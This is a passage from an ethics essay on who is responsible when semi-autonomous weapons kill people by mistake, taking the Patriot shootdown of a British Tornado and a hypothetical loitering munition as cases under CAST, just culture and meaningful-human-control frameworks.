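An inquiry has to look at the circumstances to decide whether an operator could have done better. Leveson asks investigators to work out why a decision made sense to the person who made it, and in CAST they do this for each level of the control structure. In the Patriot case, people at every level seem to have had reasons for their decisions. The crew had a minute to react, the battalion lacked its usual data link, and the combined headquarters was coordinating a war.

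If the crew's circumstances excuse it, the same reasoning seems to excuse the battalion and everyone above it. Nobody would then be responsible for the deaths of Kevin Main and David Williams, although people made all the decisions that led to them.

A person's circumstances can explain a decision without excusing it, but this argument treats every explanation as an excuse. Thompson's test is whether the act or omission came from compulsion or ignorance, and he adds that people who did not know of a defect often should have. So an inquiry also has to find out what opportunity each person had to learn about the problem and act on it. The crew had one minute and no other source to consult. The battalion could have sent narrower criteria by voice through the neighbouring battery before the Tornado took off, so it would need much better reasons than the crew's to be excused.

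A CAST analysis can supply much of what an inquiry needs for this comparison, because it records what each controller knew, what it could do and how. Somebody still has to judge whether an opportunity was good enough. The British Ministry of Defence's *Safety leadership guide* says that in an organization that learns, actions and decisions are "understood before they are judged", which sensibly leaves room for judgment afterwards. But if senior people tend to blame workers, as the studies Leveson cites suggest, a board of senior officers may find a headquarters' workload a more convincing excuse than a crew's. Including members from outside the chain of command would help.

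### People who accept the loss

Leveson's definition of an accident assumes that the loss is undesired, and she observes that most people are not malicious and do their best with the information they have. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone in the Patriot case was willing to lose a friendly aircraft. But a method that assumes the loss is undesired will have trouble with cases in which someone was willing to accept it.

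Suppose one officer at the battalion does not know that the battery's criteria are broad enough to match a returning jet. A second officer knows this and realizes that a crew might shoot down an ally, but leaves the criteria alone because preparing new ones would take an afternoon. In a table of control actions, both officers have the same entry: "did not instruct the battery to narrow the criteria". A briefing can correct the first officer's process model, but it would not help with the second officer, whose model is already accurate.

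An analyst could still describe the second officer's behaviour as a problem of control. Leveson counts self-interest among the social controls that can keep behaviour safe. As an example of its absence, she mentions one explanation of the 2009 financial crisis: when investment banks went public, shareholders took on the risk and bankers lost their personal reasons for limiting it. The second officer is in a similar position, because the aircrews bear the risk. The analyst might therefore recommend inspections, or make the officer fly on one of the returning aircraft.

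These remedies may work, but they don't address what was wrong with the decision, which is that the officer valued an afternoon more than two people's lives. A court would want to know this, and would treat the officer differently again if the aim had been to get the Tornado shot down. Analysts using STPA-Sec can include an officer with that aim as an adversary, but they do so to prevent the attack rather than to judge the officer.

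When someone has been reckless, finding fault may also improve safety. An officer who knowingly accepts a danger to others may do it again in their next post, so somebody has to identify that officer and consider removing them. Investigators need not do this during the safety inquiry, but the hazard remains if nobody ever does it.

### A duty nobody had

The real battalion may have been in a third position, in which nobody had the duty to narrow the criteria. McCarthy did not establish that anyone did. If nobody had that duty, then nobody failed to carry it out, and no officer would be responsible for the deaths. Braham and van Hees call this a responsibility void.

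Writers on autonomous weapons usually call this a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 for machines that learn. He argued that if neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what a machine will do after it has learned from experience, it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for it. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He concluded that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine itself could justly be held responsible for a war crime committed by the weapon, and that it would therefore be wrong to use such weapons.

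If there was a responsibility gap in the Patriot case, it was of an older kind that comes from the way a force assigns duties. The software applied criteria that people had written and had not learned anything on its own. An engineer could have read the criteria and seen that they were too broad for Iraq. A force could therefore ban all learning software from its weapons and still have gaps like this.

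Leveson says that people have to divide responsibility for enforcing safety constraints among suitable groups. In her example, one group analyses hazards, its manager must ensure that it has the resources, skills and authority to do so, and higher managers oversee the policy and the budget. These duties come with a post, and philosophers and lawyers call them role responsibilities. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare list safety responsibilities first among the results that CAST should give for each component, so a CAST analysis already records much of what someone would need to decide who had which role.

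If someone has a duty to allocate duties, a missing controller at one level can mean that someone higher up has failed. In the Patriot case, the combined headquarters was the lowest level with authority over both the battery and the Tornado. It was well placed to make sure that somebody chose the battery's settings, though it didn't have to choose them itself.

That makes its commanders accountable for giving nobody the job. Whether they also deserve blame depends on whether they were negligent, meaning they failed to take the care reasonably expected of someone in their position. Two facts count against them: the coalition was flying thousands of aircraft over batteries that fired at missiles, and Mode 4, the encrypted identification system, had already performed poorly in many exercises. But the staff may not have known how broad the criteria were, or that this battery was using them unchanged.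 The public record does not settle whether they were negligent, but it shows what an inquiry would need to ask.

Military law has a comparable standard. In the Lieber Institute's essay, Gerald Mako explains that commanders can be liable for violations that they knew or should have known were likely and took no reasonable steps to prevent. He first says that this doctrine scarcely applies to autonomous weapons because it presupposes control over human subordinates, but later recommends it as a key way to hold commanders to account for deploying a weapon with foreseeable, serious defects. He may mean that courts should extend the doctrine, but he does not explain how they would overcome his objection. The doctrine would not have covered the Patriot case anyway, since it concerns war crimes, and shooting down an ally by mistake is not normally one. The "should have known" standard is still useful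 because it keeps people from escaping responsibility by not looking for problems.

Once a ministry learns from an STPA hazard analysis that nobody retests its software, it can no longer plead ignorance if the next version kills someone. Officials who fear blame may therefore prefer not to commission the analysis. A government could counter this by also treating the failure to look for missing controllers as negligence. It would have to apply the rule with some restraint, because even trained people in trials of these methods overlooked causes that others found.

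### What the injured are owed

If the army had narrowed the criteria, assigned every duty and repaired every identification system after the shootdown, it would have protected later aircrews. But the families of Main and Williams could still reasonably want to know who had decided what, whether anyone accepted that the decision was wrong, and whether anyone was sorry.

The families received part of an answer from the British inquiry's public summary, but the summary leaves out most of the recommendations, and the full American study is classified. The minister was probably right that no single cause was to blame, but a family told this may still not know who should have prevented any of the causes.

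Civilians are likely to get much less. The farmer killed by the hypothetical loitering munition lived in a country where the army was only passing through, and his family may not know which unit launched the weapon. Mako points out that people who seek compensation often run into state immunity, which protects governments from being sued. If a case goes ahead, the weapon's design and training data may be secret, so the family may be unable to prove what went wrong.

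The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has tried to reconcile learning with accountability under the name "just culture". His book *Just Culture* distinguishes accountability that looks back to assign blame from accountability that looks forward to what should change. In the forward-looking kind, the people involved explain what they did and why, and help to put things right, but they need not be punished. Dekker also connects accountability with discretionary space, the room a person had to decide. The battalion seems to have had much more of this space than the crew, so it would have more to account for.

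The account a safety investigator needs overlaps a good deal with the one a family wants. If a battalion officer explains why nobody narrowed the criteria, engineers can use the explanation to change the procedure, and the families learn something they are entitled to know. In his later work on restorative justice, Dekker first asks what the people who were hurt need, and then who is obliged to provide it.

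This would not satisfy everyone, because some families will want punishment. The reckless officer who saved an afternoon also should not be treated the same as a crew that made an honest mistake in one minute. An armed force therefore still has to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Dekker stresses that people draw this line, and that it matters who they are. If the headquarters that failed to assign a duty also decides which officers behaved unacceptably, it may well draw the line so that only its subordinates can be blamed.

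Hospitals have faced the same problem. In 2009 the physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued for combining "no blame" with penalties for colleagues who keep ignoring a proven precaution, such as washing their hands, after the hospital has made it easy to follow. Dekker and Thomas Hugh published a reply the next year. Wachter and Pronovost's condition that the precaution first be made easy to follow would transfer well to armed forces. It would be unfair to punish a battalion for not sending settings over a link it did not have, but much less unfair if it had a working link, a clear instruction and enough time.

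### Tracking and tracing

Just culture deals mainly with what happens after someone has died. Philosophers have also tried to specify what a system must be like beforehand so that somebody can answer for it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) responded to the worry about responsibility gaps with two conditions for meaningful human control.

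The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. A weapon that keeps attacking after the enemy has left and villagers have returned does not meet this condition, because its behaviour no longer responds to the reasons people had for sending it.

The tracing condition requires that the outcome of the system's operation can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use. Besides having helped to cause the outcome, this person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also understand that, because of their role, others may rightly praise or blame them for those effects.

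The Patriot battery did badly on both conditions. Everyone on the coalition's side had an overwhelming reason not to kill the Tornado's crew, but the software's classification did not respond to that reason. On tracing, the battery's crew knew too little about false alarms to understand the danger. The developers knew why the criteria were broad, but they may not have known about the missing link, the late shipment or the routes of returning aircraft. Perhaps someone at the battalion or the headquarters understood enough, but McCarthy's analysis does not identify anyone who did.

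Here, engineering control and tracing were both poor, but one can be poor without the other. Suppose the ministry in the loitering munition example repairs every gap. No software is perfect, so the ministry sets a limit of one wrong attack for every thousand civilian vehicles the munition encounters. A laboratory tests each version against this limit. A program reads the results and releases any version that passes, and another program unlocks the munition only in surroundings that the tests covered. If the error rate in the field rises above the limit, the first program withdraws the version.

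This structure passes the engineering test because each program meets Leveson's four conditions for control, which do not require a controller to be a person. If the munition encounters 5,000 civilian vehicles a month, it will attack about five of them even when everything works as planned. The laboratory's staff know the error rate and the brigade knows the traffic, but neither knows both. The official who chose the limit copied it from the specification of an older missile and has since retired. Nobody has considered whether five wrong attacks a month are acceptable, so the deaths cannot be traced to anyone who understood the risk.

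A third program could multiply the two numbers and print the result in a monthly report. This would improve the feedback, but it would not satisfy the tracing condition unless a person read the report and recognized the decision as their own. The ministry could appoint an officer to do this, with the authority to stop the munition if five wrong attacks are too many. Without that authority, even a senior officer would only be a crumple zone, taking the blame for attacks they could not stop.

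An officer may understand that the munition will kill farmers and approve it anyway. The tracing condition is then met, because the deaths can be traced to a responsible person, but the farmers are no safer. The condition also requires at least one such person, so a ministry might stop looking after finding one, even if several people deserve part of the blame.

### Control set before launch

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) thinks the tracking condition is too demanding for a weapon. He gives the example of his office thermostat. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold. The thermostat cannot detect this, so it does not track the moral reason for warming the room. Wood argues that he still controls the thermostat and is responsible if he forgets to turn it up. International law does not require weapons to respond to moral reasons,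 because it applies to the people who use them.

Wood looks for control in the choices people make before launch. They can choose a weapon with a short range or a small warhead, restrict the time and place of the attack, and specify what the weapon's sensors must detect before it fires. For example, a weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers might be acceptable in open country at night but not beside a building site. He borrows a distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules for a weapon, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that a person who sets the rules competently has meaningful control and remains responsible, even if nobody can recall the weapon afterwards.

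This is a strong but limited reply to Matthias and Sparrow. A commander who sends an anti-tank weapon into an area full of tractors has made a bad decision, and that decision is still the commander's even though the weapon is autonomous. Wood compares it to firing a gun blindly into the air. The shooter does not control where each bullet lands, but does control the gun and is using it negligently. Wood narrows his claim by assuming that states and armed forces act in good faith and by excluding weapons that keep learning in the field.

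He also distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand over their will. An autonomous weapon can extend its user's will if the user has thought through the attack. People can hand over their will to a program that only recommends targets if they defer to it, even though a person makes every final decision. By this standard, the Patriot crew had less control than their final say over firing would suggest, because their training had taught them to defer to the software.

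It is harder to say whose will the battery was extending. Wood usually writes as though a single deployer knew the weapon's limits, chose the area and set the parameters. In Kuwait, these tasks belonged to different people, or to nobody. The developers set the criteria, commanders chose the place but did not narrow the criteria, and the crew did neither. Each of them could have done their own job competently without anyone making the overall decision on which Wood's argument depends.

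Wood says that a weapon extends its users' will only if they know it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air knows how it works, so they have control and misuse it. But a commander who never learned that a weapon confuses bulldozers with tanks apparently lacks meaningful control. If responsibility depended on control alone, this commander would be less responsible than one who had read the manual and knowingly taken the risk. An armed force can use role responsibility to avoid rewarding such ignorance, by making it a commander's duty to learn a weapon's limits and withholding the weapon until the commander has done so.
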